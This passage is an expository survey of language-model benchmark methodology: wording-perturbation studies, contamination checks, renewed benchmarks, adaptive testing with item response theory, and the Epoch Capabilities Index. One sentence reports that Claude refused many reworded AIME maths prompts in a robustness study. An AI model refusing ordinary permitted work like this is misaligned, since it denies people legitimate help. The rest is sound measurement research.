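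The share of questions a model gets right in every version also exaggerates differences in accuracy. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) asked nine models whether mathematical statements were true, using up to eight kinds of rewording. DeepSeek V3 had an accuracy of 96.4% and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 86.0%, a gap of about 10 points. DeepSeek V3 was right in every version for 82% of the theorems and Claude Haiku 4.5 for 50%, a gap of 32 points. When Thomas and Thomas shuffled each model's errors at random across the items, this second gap grew to about 40 points.

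They therefore also counted how often a rewording made a model fail a theorem it had got right in the original wording. In the invented example, the model gets 80 originals right on average and fails at least one of the four other versions for about 19 of them, a rate of 23%. On 43 theorems that all nine models got right originally, the rate was 4.7% for DeepSeek V3 and 41.9% for Haiku.

To check whether this was random variation in the answers, Thomas and Thomas asked most of the models each question eight times. Haiku consistently failed a reworded version of 35.4% of the theorems it otherwise got right, and including less consistent failures raised the figure only to 37.5%. Haiku's sensitivity to wording is therefore real, but most of the other models' results were too close to rank.

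The kind of rewording also affected the ranking. When the rewording swapped the two sides of a comparison, such as writing $0 \le \sqrt{x}$ instead of $\sqrt{x} \ge 0$, GPT-4o tied for first and Claude Sonnet 4.6 came seventh. When it replaced a term with its definition, Sonnet came third and GPT-4o seventh. The choice of rewordings can therefore favour one model, just as the choice of tasks can.

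### GSM-Symbolic and its critics

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), by researchers mostly at Apple. They turned 100 of the GSM8K school mathematics problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. They checked that each template reproduced the original answer, reviewed ten versions per template by hand, and then tested 25 models. The table shows some of the results, including those for a separate set of questions with an irrelevant clause.

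| Model | Original 100 questions | Mean of 50 versions | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Scores on the new versions were lower for 22 of the 25 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the original questions had leaked into training data. They also hypothesised that language models can't reason logically and instead imitate solution steps from their training data.

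*Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, disputed much of this. Mirzadeh and colleagues had stressed how much scores varied between versions, with a gap of over 12 points between Gemma2-9B's best and worst sets. But a gap that size could be due to chance. The standard deviation of the model's scores was 3 points, and the best and worst of 50 random draws should differ by about 4.5 standard deviations, or 13 points.

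The post then reports separate tests for each model. Only three did significantly worse on the new versions, and one did significantly better. Tests on groups of seven largely unrelated models found weak evidence of a general decline.

Some of that decline may come from harder sums. One original question involved 62 toys, but the template made from it used totals between 100 and 500. The post used a separate test of addition to estimate that Phi-3.5-mini would get all the sums in this question right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% with smaller ones. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. People also miscopy numbers or forget to carry, so their scores would probably fall too. Neither study reports how people did on the altered questions.

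Mirzadeh and colleagues replied that someone who truly understood a question would solve it whatever names it used, so any variation in scores is informative. They accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions. Their point is strongest when only the names change, because that can't make the sums harder. But in those tests, scores on the original questions were near the middle of the range for the renamed versions, so the models were inconsistent but did no better on the questions they might have memorised.

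The post's method probably missed some real drops because it treated the original and altered questions as unrelated samples. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the models, accounted for the shared templates, and found significant changes in eight. Four of these were no longer significant after they allowed for the larger numbers in the altered questions.

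Długosz and colleagues also tried other prompts on the eight models. Phi-2's drop disappeared when it could write a short program to do the sums, which suggests that arithmetic was the problem. Gemma-2b's disappeared when it was prompted to list the given quantities first. Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B were the only models whose drops they could not explain except by patterns learned in training. All 20 models were small and had publicly available weights, so the results are little guide to the best models of 2024, let alone today's.

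### Clauses that should not matter

The critics agreed that the irrelevant clauses caused large, statistically significant drops in every model's accuracy. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

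*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple hadn't released its questions, so Opus wrote new clauses for 945 questions. At first the original result held up, and accuracy fell by nearly as much as before for the version of GPT-4o that Apple had tested. But many of the clauses could reasonably affect the answer. In one, three of a basketball player's shots "were later reviewed and confirmed as 2-pointers instead of 3-pointers".

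GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the 945 clauses truly irrelevant. On those questions, the three models' scores dropped by 0 to 2 points, which was not statistically significant. This is good evidence that ambiguity caused most of the drop in the new test, and it may have caused much of the original drop.

The filter may have hidden some real failures. If GPT-5.5 tends to misread the same clauses as the other models, it will label those clauses ambiguous and remove them. Opus kept 36% of the clauses when it did the filtering, compared with 12% for GPT-5.5, and the two models' judgments agreed only modestly. The drop was indistinguishable from zero with either filter, but human judgments would be more convincing. The kiwi question, at least, seems clear enough that subtracting five is a mistake.

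### Telling memory from difficulty

If altered questions are harder, scores will fall even for a model that has memorised nothing. To separate the two effects, researchers can make the same kind of change to questions the model can't have seen:

$$\text{effect of familiarity} \approx \text{drop on familiar items} - \text{drop on unfamiliar items}.$$

For *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of competition problems, with 164 from the part that developers may train on and 115 from the test part. Twelve doctoral students then wrote a simple and a hard version of each problem, making as few edits as possible. Both versions had a different answer from the original, but the original solution method still worked only for the simple one.

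The clearest sign of memorisation came from MetaMath-13B, a small mathematics model. On problems from the training part, its accuracy fell from 32.3% on the originals to 7.3% on the simple versions. On problems from the test part, its accuracy rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. Harder questions can't explain the difference of about 28 points between these changes. For o1-mini, one of the strongest models in the study, accuracy fell by less than a point on the training part and rose on the test part.

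The hard versions lowered the scores of all 18 models.

| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |

These drops alone are weak evidence of memorisation, because the hard versions require more advanced mathematics. The mistakes are more informative. In one original problem, three people are picked at random from ten at a round table, and the chance that they are sitting together is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in order, and the second must be sitting next to both the first and the third, which lowers the chance to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes treated this as the original problem and answered 1/12.

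Huang and colleagues read 20 errors from each of two models and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude's to the model misapplying what it had learned from the original problem. These figures are rough because the samples are small, but a further experiment supports them. When the researchers showed models the original problem with its solution, the models solved some hard versions they had previously failed but failed some they had previously solved. Most models gained less than 5 points overall.

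### Newer models and reworded text

The strongest recent models seem to cope well with superficial changes to mathematics problems. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) applied 13 text changes to problems from AIME, the mathematics competition. Leading models were largely unaffected, except that Claude refused many of the altered prompts. A refusal lowers the score, but it isn't evidence that a model had memorised the original problem. Some models with public weights lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average.

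*Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance* (2026) similarly finds that models become more consistent as they get better at a task. Memorisation would make models do well on a question's original wording but badly on paraphrases, and the paper finds few questions where this happened.

Small changes can still affect close comparisons. *perturber* cites work by Romanou and colleagues in which a single change reversed the order of two models in 63% of cases. One reason, *Brittlebench* (2026) suggests, is that once many models have mastered a benchmark's content, they differ mainly in how they handle its wording.

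*AgentPerturb* (2026) tested ten leading models as agents on 25 tasks from each of its benchmarks, with 12 altered versions of each task. Among models with identical scores on the original tasks, scores fell by very different amounts on the altered ones. All the agents used the same harness, so differences between harnesses can't explain this.

### Renaming a whole code base

In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) disguised the software tasks in SWE-bench Verified. They reworded the task descriptions, renamed files and functions, reordered parts of the code, and rewrote some of it without changing what it did. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, could become `LedgerSuite`. They checked that the original fault remained and that everything else still worked.

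| Model | Original code | Disguised code |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 36.2% |

Gemini's scores cover only the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of leakage, so they aren't directly comparable with the others. For the three models tested on each change separately, renaming had the largest effect, 6.0 to 7.4 points. Rewording the task description didn't change the two GPT models' scores and lowered DeepSeek's by 2 points.

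Unfamiliar names can make code harder for anyone to follow, especially if "Query" becomes "Ledger", so a model may score lower on disguised tasks even if it has never seen the originals. To test for this, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 tasks that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini and so could not have been in its training data. The model passed 17.3% of them with or without the disguise. Disguising the tasks in SWE-bench Verified lowered its score by 11.2 points, which suggests that familiarity with the original tasks explains the whole loss.

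This is the right control, but it is small, since the model passed only 19 of the new tasks. If the disguise had removed the same proportion of passes as before, about a quarter, the model would have lost only four or five, and chance could hide a loss of that size. The number of steps is better evidence. GPT-5.4-mini took 76% more steps when the SWE-bench tasks were disguised but only 8% more when the new ones were, and it spent most of the extra steps on SWE-bench navigating the code.

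So GPT-5.4-mini probably benefited from knowing these projects. It still solved more than a third of the disguised tasks, which suggests it also had some understanding of the code.

### Checking the altered questions

Altering questions can also introduce errors, especially when a language model writes the new versions. Thomas and Thomas checked 15 rewordings of connecting phrases in their own data and found seven were wrong. Some had changed "if" to "if and only if", which made a true theorem false. A model that correctly rejected the new statement lost a point and looked inconsistent.

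One way to find faulty rewordings with little effort is to flag any that most models fail after passing the original question. On MathCheck, a published benchmark, this exposed four faulty rewordings among 129 groups of questions. Removing them moved GPT-4o from second to fourth among the four models compared. A person still needs to check the flagged items, because the models may share a real weakness. The method also misses a faulty rewording if its answer happens to match the answer key.

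*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applies seven kinds of change to the 100 questions behind GSM-Symbolic, each at five strengths, and keeps only the versions that pass a validity check. Using several strengths helps show whether a model's accuracy falls gradually or suddenly.

### Training on the templates

Once a template is public, developers can generate thousands of questions from it and train a model on them. The model could learn to multiply the amount by $m/12$ in every question about prepaid expenses, and it would then do well however often the names and numbers changed. Its consistent scores would no longer show whether it could handle an unfamiliar bookkeeping problem.

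Researchers already produce training data this way. In *Question Begets Question* (2026), a model rewrites competition problems so that they require the same skill in a new situation. For example, counting the zeros at the end of 100! in base 10 becomes counting them in base 12.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tried this on a small scale by training Phi-3.5 on 10,000 questions with one extra clause, made from 50 templates that weren't used in the test. The model improved slightly on test questions with one extra clause but got worse on those with two. An experiment on one small model isn't enough to establish how well such training generalises, but it shows why a test should include kinds of changes that weren't in the training questions.

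Testers can also keep some templates secret for a held-out test. Chen and colleagues instead draw a new disguise when the test begins, so a developer can't train on the exact version in advance. But their code is public, and a developer could still train a model on thousands of other disguises.

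## Tests that are renewed or that adapt to the model

Altered questions require the same skill as the originals, so a developer can still train a model on the pattern behind them. Testers can instead keep replacing the questions, or choose each question based on how the model has done so far.

### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a question that nobody had written when its developer collected the training data. LiveBench and LiveCodeBench rely on this. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes LiveBench as a test updated monthly with new problems from recent challenges in programming, mathematics and reasoning. LiveCodeBench keeps adding new problems from programming contests.

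The rule is to score a model only on questions published after its training data ends. Suppose an association of accountants publishes 200 new bookkeeping questions every month. If a model's training data ends on 31 January, the association can test it on questions from February onwards. For a later model whose data ends in April, it has to use questions from May onwards. Every question eventually becomes too old to use on new models, so the association has to keep writing more.

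Testers can also use question dates to look for memorisation. Suppose a model scores 80% on questions from before its training cut-off and 65% on later ones. The later questions may be harder, so the testers also run a model whose training data covers both periods. If that model's score falls by 5 points, memorisation may account for the other 10 points of the first model's 15-point drop.

Using only questions published after a model's stated training cut-off doesn't fully prevent contamination. Developers often continue training a model after that date, and they don't always disclose what they add. An agent with web access can look up a problem published yesterday. A contest writer may also reuse an old idea, so a near copy of a new question may have been online for years.

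For software tasks, the laborious part of renewal is getting each project's code to run. Jiang, Lo and Liu (2025), in *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models*, explain how two newer benchmarks automate it. SWE-bench-Live uses an agent that reads a project's documentation, then tries and debugs the installation commands until the software works. SWE-rebench continuously collects tasks from GitHub and validates them. Automation keeps the tasks fresh, but it doesn't ensure that the tests are fair. Many of the broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro had tests that ran properly but rejected good solutions.

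Some evidence suggests that renewing a benchmark delays saturation. Hudson tracked how far apart the ten best recent models scored on several coding benchmarks between 2022 and 2026. The scores soon bunched together on HumanEval and MBPP, whose problems stay the same, but remained further apart on LiveCodeBench, which adds new contest problems. The newer problems may also have been harder, so renewal may not explain the whole difference.

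### Comparing scores from different months

Suppose model A scored 70% on the association's March questions and model B scores 76% on its June questions. The June questions may be easier. Even if they aren't, the difference between scores on two separate sets of 200 questions has a margin of error of nearly 9 points, so chance could explain the whole gap.

The association could solve this by running A again in June. If A now scores 75%, B leads by only 1 point. The June questions are newer than both models, so the comparison is fair to both, and the association can pair their answers question by question. Giving B the March questions would be less fair, because its training data runs to April and could include them. However, the association has to rerun every old model with each new set of questions, and some companies withdraw old models from sale.

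Testers can also replace only part of the test each month and use the remaining questions to compare scores across months. Suppose model A took the March test and model B took the June test. If they do equally well on the questions the two tests share, a gap on the rest probably reflects a difference in the questions' difficulty. But the shared questions have had the most time to leak.

Indices that combine many benchmarks have the same problem on a larger scale. Artificial Analysis had planned a new version of its Intelligence Index for months, but held back updates to keep the index stable while companies launched major models. In September 2026 it decided it could wait no longer. It dropped GPQA-Diamond, which the leading models had saturated, added two tests of office work and long documents, and gave more weight to questions that developers can't see (Artificial Analysis, 2026). As with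 CursorBench, scores are comparable only within one version of the index.

Hudson makes such changes automatically in an index for banks. Each benchmark's weight is the product of three numbers between 0 and 1, which measure how well it separates the ten best recent models, how many recent models have a score on it, and how new those models are. A benchmark with 0.9, 0.2 and 0.3 gets a weight of 0.054, so it hardly counts. Old benchmarks lose their influence without anyone having to remove them. Hudson acknowledges that a specialised test of banking compliance gets a low weight if few companies report it, however useful it would be to a bank.

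### Questions written to defeat a model

People can also write questions that a particular model gets wrong, instead of waiting for new contest problems. Kiela and colleagues introduced Dynabench in 2021 to organise this for language tasks. A person wrote an example, saw the current model's answer at once and tried again until the model failed. Once developers had built a better model, people could start a new round against it, so the test could get harder as models improved.

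Writing questions to target one model's mistakes helps find its weaknesses, but it is a poor way to compare models. Suppose writers test model A and discover that it miscounts the days whenever an insurance policy runs through a leap year. They write 200 questions about leap years, and A fails nearly all of them. Model B handles leap years well but makes mistakes with foreign currencies, which the questions don't cover. B scores 90%, but the writers could have produced the opposite result by targeting B instead. Selecting existing questions because one model gets them wrong distorts the comparison in the same way.

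The writers could target four models equally, including A and B, and then compare A and B only on the questions written against the other two. This removes the direct disadvantage of facing questions written against the model itself, but A would still be at some disadvantage if one of the other two models came from its developer and shared its weaknesses.

The number of attempts writers need to make a model fail is also useful for comparing models. If equally skilled writers need 3 attempts on average to make model A fail and 12 to make model B fail, B is probably harder to fool. This average takes into account the questions a model answers correctly before it fails, which a test made only of its failures leaves out.

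### Agent Island

Models can also be tested by competing against each other. *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026) describes a game modelled on the television show *Survivor*. Seven models are chosen at random and play under made-up names. In each round they talk in private, make speeches and vote one player out. After five rounds two players remain, and the five losers vote for the winner. A model cannot memorise the answers, because the other players respond to what it does. There is also no maximum score, since a new model can always beat the current best.

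Each model $i$ has a skill $\lambda_i$, and its chance of winning a game is

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j \lambda_j},$$

where the sum covers all seven players. A model with a skill of 5.64 would win about 48% of games against six opponents with a skill of 1 each ($5.64/11.64$), while equal players would each win 14%.

Murphy ran 999 games with 49 models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64 and won 68 of its 152 games. GPT-5.2 followed with 3.10 and GPT-5.3-codex with 2.86. The margins of error are wide (3.73 to 7.97 for GPT-5.5), partly because each game has only one winner. GPT-5.5 is still clearly ahead, but the order of the next two is uncertain.

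In finals between models from different companies, voters from a finalist's own company were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support it than other voters were. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's finalists and 3.7 for Anthropic's, though the Anthropic figure could be due to chance. The players were anonymous, so voters may have recognised a familiar style or preferred arguments like their own.

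This favours a company with many models in the pool, and OpenAI had 11 of the 49. It probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead, because OpenAI's older o4-mini could benefit from the same votes and won none of its 30 games. But the scoring formula assumes that a model's skill doesn't depend on which other models are playing, and Murphy accepts that the voting casts doubt on this assumption.

A high score is also evidence of only a narrow set of skills. Winning requires persuasion and a sense of when to betray an ally, which help little with tasks such as calculating depreciation. Developers could also train a model on the game, since Murphy has published the records of all 999 games. That would be practice rather than memorisation, but it could still improve the model's play more than its general negotiating ability.

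### How much one question reveals

An adaptive test has a fixed pool of questions but chooses which ones to give each model based on its earlier answers. If a model has just solved a difficult consolidation of two companies' accounts, asking it to add up a column of receipts would reveal little more about its ability. Educational testing has worked this way for decades, using a family of statistical models called item response theory.

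The version that most of this work builds on gives the chance that a test-taker answers a question correctly as

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $b$ is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The question's discrimination, $a$, is how sharply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. If $a$ is large, test-takers with ability slightly below $b$ usually answer incorrectly, and those slightly above it usually answer correctly. If $a$ is near zero, strong and weak test-takers do about equally well, so the question is little help in telling them apart.

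Researchers estimate $a$ and $b$ from a table that shows which of many earlier models got which questions right. They can then calculate how much the answer to a question would narrow down a new model's ability. This quantity is the question's information:

$$I = a^2 P(1-P).$$

For a model with $\theta = 2$ and questions with $a = 1$, a question with $b = 2$ has $P = 0.5$, so its information is 0.25. An easy question with $b = -1$ has $P \approx 0.953$, so its information is about 0.045. The harder question gives about 5.5 times as much information because the model was almost certain to get the easy one right.

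The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total information. To reduce it to 0.3, the testers need about 44 questions like the harder one or 246 like the easy one. If the questions are as well matched as the harder one but have a discrimination of 2 rather than 1, they need about 11.

### Choosing the next question

A test might start with a bell curve of possible abilities, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first bookkeeping question has a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1. If the model gets it right, its most likely ability rises to about 0.40. The program then selects the unused question that gives the most information at that level. If all the questions discriminate equally well, that question will have a difficulty near 0.4. Another right answer raises the estimate to about 0.74, and a wrong one lowers it to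 about 0.07. The program repeats these steps until it has used a fixed number of questions or the standard error is small enough.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, tried this on six benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K. They estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from the results of 102 models. Then they tested each of six other models at 61 to 94 points during its training, when developers need frequent measurements that use little compute.

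The researchers compared the adaptive test with ordinary accuracy on randomly chosen questions. To check how well each method ranked models, they used the results on one benchmark to predict the models' ranks on another that tests a similar ability, and measured the error. They also measured how much the scores fluctuated from one point in training to the next. Lower numbers are better on both measures.

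| Questions per benchmark | Ranking error, random | Ranking error, adaptive | Fluctuation, random | Fluctuation, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 10.1 | 29.0 | 10.7 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 8.8 | 19.1 | 6.5 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 8.7 | 19.8 | 6.1 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.3 | 10.2 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen questions ranked the models almost as well as 500 random ones. With 500 questions, the adaptive test ranked them only slightly better than the random one but still halved the fluctuation.

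Hofmann and colleagues also used item response theory to score models on randomly chosen questions, which separated the effect of the scoring from that of the selection. With 100 questions, the new scoring reduced the ranking error from 16.9 to 10.6, and adaptive selection reduced it further to 8.7. The scoring reduced the fluctuation only from 19.8 to 17.8, and adaptive selection then reduced it to 6.1. Most of the improvement in ranking therefore came from the scoring, while most of the reduction in fluctuation came from the selection. This helps explain why earlier critics found item response theory disappointing. The methods they examined used it to pick one small fixed set of questions for every model, and the resulting scores fluctuated more than ordinary accuracy.

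The adaptive test also picked fewer questions with wrong answer keys. On average, 100 random MMLU questions included 0.75 with known labelling errors, compared with 0.01 in 100 adaptively chosen ones. A wrong key causes good models to be marked wrong, which lowers the question's discrimination, so the program rarely picks that question.

In one trial, Hofmann and colleagues stopped asking a model questions when the standard error fell below the average gap between neighbouring models on a public leaderboard. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, this took about 20 questions early in training and more than 80 midway through.

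### How much adaptive tests save

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, used a much larger collection of results, from more than 3,000 finished models. Their formula adds a third number for each question, $c$, for the chance that even a weak model gets it right:

$$P(\text{correct}) = c + \frac{1-c}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}.$$

The ATLAS program picks at random among the five most informative questions, so that it doesn't keep using the same few. Each test has at least 30 questions and at most 500, and ends when the standard error reaches a chosen limit.

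Li and colleagues report that their adaptive test, ATLAS, needed an average of 41 of the 5,600 questions in the HellaSwag pool. Its ability estimates differed from those based on the whole pool by 0.157 on average, on a scale where most models lie between −3 and 3. Estimates from 100 randomly chosen questions differed by 0.240 on average.

The advantage is much smaller if we convert the results back into accuracy. The table shows the average difference from each model's accuracy on the whole pool, using the strictest stopping limit.

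| Benchmark | Adaptive questions | Error, adaptive | Error, 100 random questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande | 70 | 4.8 points | 4.9 points |
| TruthfulQA | 48 | 2.3 points | 2.1 points |
| HellaSwag | 41 | 2.0 points | 2.4 points |

Anyone can therefore get most of the saving on HellaSwag by drawing 100 of its 5,600 questions at random. The adaptive program saves about 60 more questions. An average error of 2 to 5 points is fine for a rough check during development, but it is as large as many gaps between leading models.

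The reported precision also seems overstated. If the standard error is 0.1 and the errors follow a bell curve, the average error should be about 0.08. It was 0.064 on TruthfulQA but about 0.16 on WinoGrande and HellaSwag. The larger errors may partly reflect errors in the whole-pool estimates and the slightly different method Li and colleagues used to calculate them. Even so, testers shouldn't treat the standard error at which such a test stops as the full margin of error.

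Estimates of ability can also be less accurate for new models. Li and colleagues estimated the properties of the questions in ARC, the school science test, from 2,998 models released before May 2024, then tested 322 later models. At the strictest limit, the average error in ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. Hofmann and colleagues explain that the problem is worst for the best models. If no earlier model could solve a group of questions, the program cannot rank those questions by difficulty, yet a new record-holder will soon be given them. Testers therefore have to update the estimates of the questions' properties as better models appear.

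Researchers have since tried the method in other areas. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same loop to safety tests, and *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a study of medical knowledge that used simulations and 38 language models. Agent tests would benefit most, because a single task can cost several dollars. But these tests often have only about 100 tasks, and few models have attempted all of them in the same harness, so there is less data for estimating each task's properties.

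An adaptive test also helps keep questions secret. A developer that logs every request sees 41 questions instead of 5,600, and another model will receive mostly different ones. In Li and colleagues' tests, two models shared on average between 11% and 23% of their questions, depending on the benchmark. But each question counts for more, so a few memorised answers can distort the score more than they would on a long test.

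### What an ability estimate rewards

Two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, two models both scored 83.3% on WinoGrande, but their estimated abilities were 1.2 and 0.6. The model with the higher estimate did better on hard questions and worse on easy ones.

It is tempting to conclude that hard questions earn more credit. In the basic formula, though, if two models answer the same questions, the answers affect the estimate only through

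$$\sum_j a_j u_j,$$

where $u_j$ is 1 for a right answer to question $j$ and 0 for a wrong one. The difficulties drop out, and each right answer counts in proportion to its question's discrimination. The first model benefited because the harder questions on this test also tended to discriminate better.

A question's discrimination depends on how well its results agree with the rest of the test. Li and colleagues remove any question whose results correlate at less than 0.1 with the models' total scores. This removes many faulty questions, but it can also remove good questions about a separate skill. If 190 bookkeeping questions concern ordinary entries and 10 concern foreign subsidiaries, the filter may remove questions about subsidiaries, and a model that is unusually good at them may get little credit for it. The test would then be more consistent but cover less of bookkeeping. Li and colleagues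 recommend rules that make an adaptive test cover every subject, which would help if the filter keeps the subsidiary questions.

Their evidence that the estimates are useful is still quite good. They split each benchmark randomly in half and ranked the models on each half. On WinoGrande, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.943 when based on accuracy and 0.981 when based on ability estimates. The gain was larger between different tests. The correlation between rankings on GSM8K and on MMLU's elementary mathematics questions was 0.504 using accuracy and 0.738 using ability estimates.

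### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses a related formula to put many benchmarks on one scale. In its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, a whole benchmark takes the place of a single question:

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)}}.$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. Epoch AI's *Overview* lists 41 benchmarks in the index.

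Models don't all need to take the same benchmarks, as long as enough of them have taken more than one. Suppose an old model scores 80% on an easy test and 20% on a hard one, and a new model has taken only the hard test and scores 80%. If both tests have a slope of 0.1, the old model's capability is 13.9 points above the easy test's difficulty and 13.9 below the hard one's. The new model's capability is 13.9 points above the hard test's difficulty, so it is 27.7 points higher than the old model's. The formula also predicts that the new model would score about 98% on the easy test, so there is no need to run it.

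The slope shows how wide a range of models a benchmark can separate. If all its questions are about equally hard, a small gain in capability moves the score a lot, but only for models near that level. If the questions range from easy to very hard, the benchmark covers more models but separates similar ones less well, as *a benchmark is a sensor* points out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. A model needs about 13 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on ARC-AGI (slope 0.21), and about 35 more to do so on WeirdML (slope 0.08).

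The units are arbitrary, since Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and places every other model relative to these two. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 reported a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, 5 points above GPT-6 Astra. On a benchmark where GPT-6 Astra would score 50%, Fable's expected score would be about 60% with WeirdML's slope or 74% with ARC-AGI's. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2. Neither model met Epoch AI's standard for an employee when Hong tested them on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

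Small differences in the index need caution because Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results arrive, which can shift a model's value even if its own scores haven't changed. GPT-6 Astra's value was 166 in an earlier Epoch AI analysis and 169 in November.

Some inputs are also less reliable than others. Companies may publish only their best results, so Epoch AI adds results from its own tests and independent leaderboards. The estimated difficulty of a new benchmark is uncertain too. If nearly every model scores close to zero, the data can't distinguish a hard benchmark from an extremely hard one. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the index, says the difficulty estimates in such cases are probably somewhat too high.

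### One ability or several

The ECI is based on the assumption that a single number can describe what a model can do. Epoch AI's own figures show where this assumption fails. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee compares separate indices for the two fields.

| Model | General | Mathematics | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 166 | 170 | 164 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 164 | not given | 167 |

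A firm that wants help with software would choose a different model from one that goes by the general index. The choice of benchmarks also matters, since adding more mathematics tests would tend to help Astra. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves also distorts the index, because it gives that benchmark about twice the weight.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* found a similar pattern in older models. Several Claude models did better than the formula predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on a test of recognising places in pictures, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the opposite. The paper also cites an analysis by Burnham, in which two factors explained most of the variation in scores. One resembled general capability, and Burnham called the other "Claudiness", meaning strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

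The single number still explained an average of 71% of the variation between models on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, partly because the researchers fitted the formula to those same scores. In a better test, they checked whether it predicts something outside the index, using estimates of how long a software task a model can complete, measured by the time people need for it. The index explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of that time, compared with 75% for GPQA-Diamond and a median of 62% across the 18 benchmarks with enough data.

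Hofmann and colleagues, however, found that estimating a separate ability for each of their six benchmarks worked better than fitting one ability across all of them. It also worked better than a more complicated model that allowed several abilities at once. A single scale is therefore reasonable for a large difference, such as the 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. For a difference of 2 or 3 points, the buyer should look at results in the relevant field. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns against using the separate indices to compare how fast fields are improving, because the method forces all of them to rise at the same overall pace.

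### What leaked questions do to difficulty

Item response theory doesn't detect contamination by itself. If many of the earlier models had memorised a question, its estimated difficulty will be too low. For example, models with an ability of 0 should have a 27% chance of solving a question with a discrimination of 1 and a true difficulty of 1. If 30% of them have memorised the answer, 49% get it right, and the estimated difficulty falls from 1 to about 0.05. If a new model that has never seen the question then fails it, the model's ability estimate falls too much, because the question is harder than its estimated difficulty.

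Li and colleagues' formula can partly correct for leaked answers. If the same share $c$ of models at every ability level has memorised the answer to a question, the results follow the same curve as lucky guesses, so the program gives the question a high $c$ and counts a right answer for less. But leaks probably reach newer models, which are usually stronger, more than older ones. The strong models then pass and the weak ones fail, so the question seems to discriminate between them very well, and an adaptive test will pick it more often.

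The ECI has the same weakness for whole benchmarks. If a leak raises every model's score on one benchmark from around 50% to 60%, the index rates that benchmark as about 5 points easier if its slope matches WeirdML's, or 2 points easier if it matches ARC-AGI's, and the models' ratings barely change. If the leak helps only one company's models, the index counts part of the gain as capability. This error will be largest for a model with few other results, and Epoch AI requires only four. It acknowledges that developers can also tune models to particular benchmarks, and sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively. If so, the index understates how far open-weight models trail closed ones.

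Testers could estimate a question's difficulty using only models whose training data ended before the question appeared. But for an old question, most of those models are weak, so testers would learn little about how hard the question is for today's best models.
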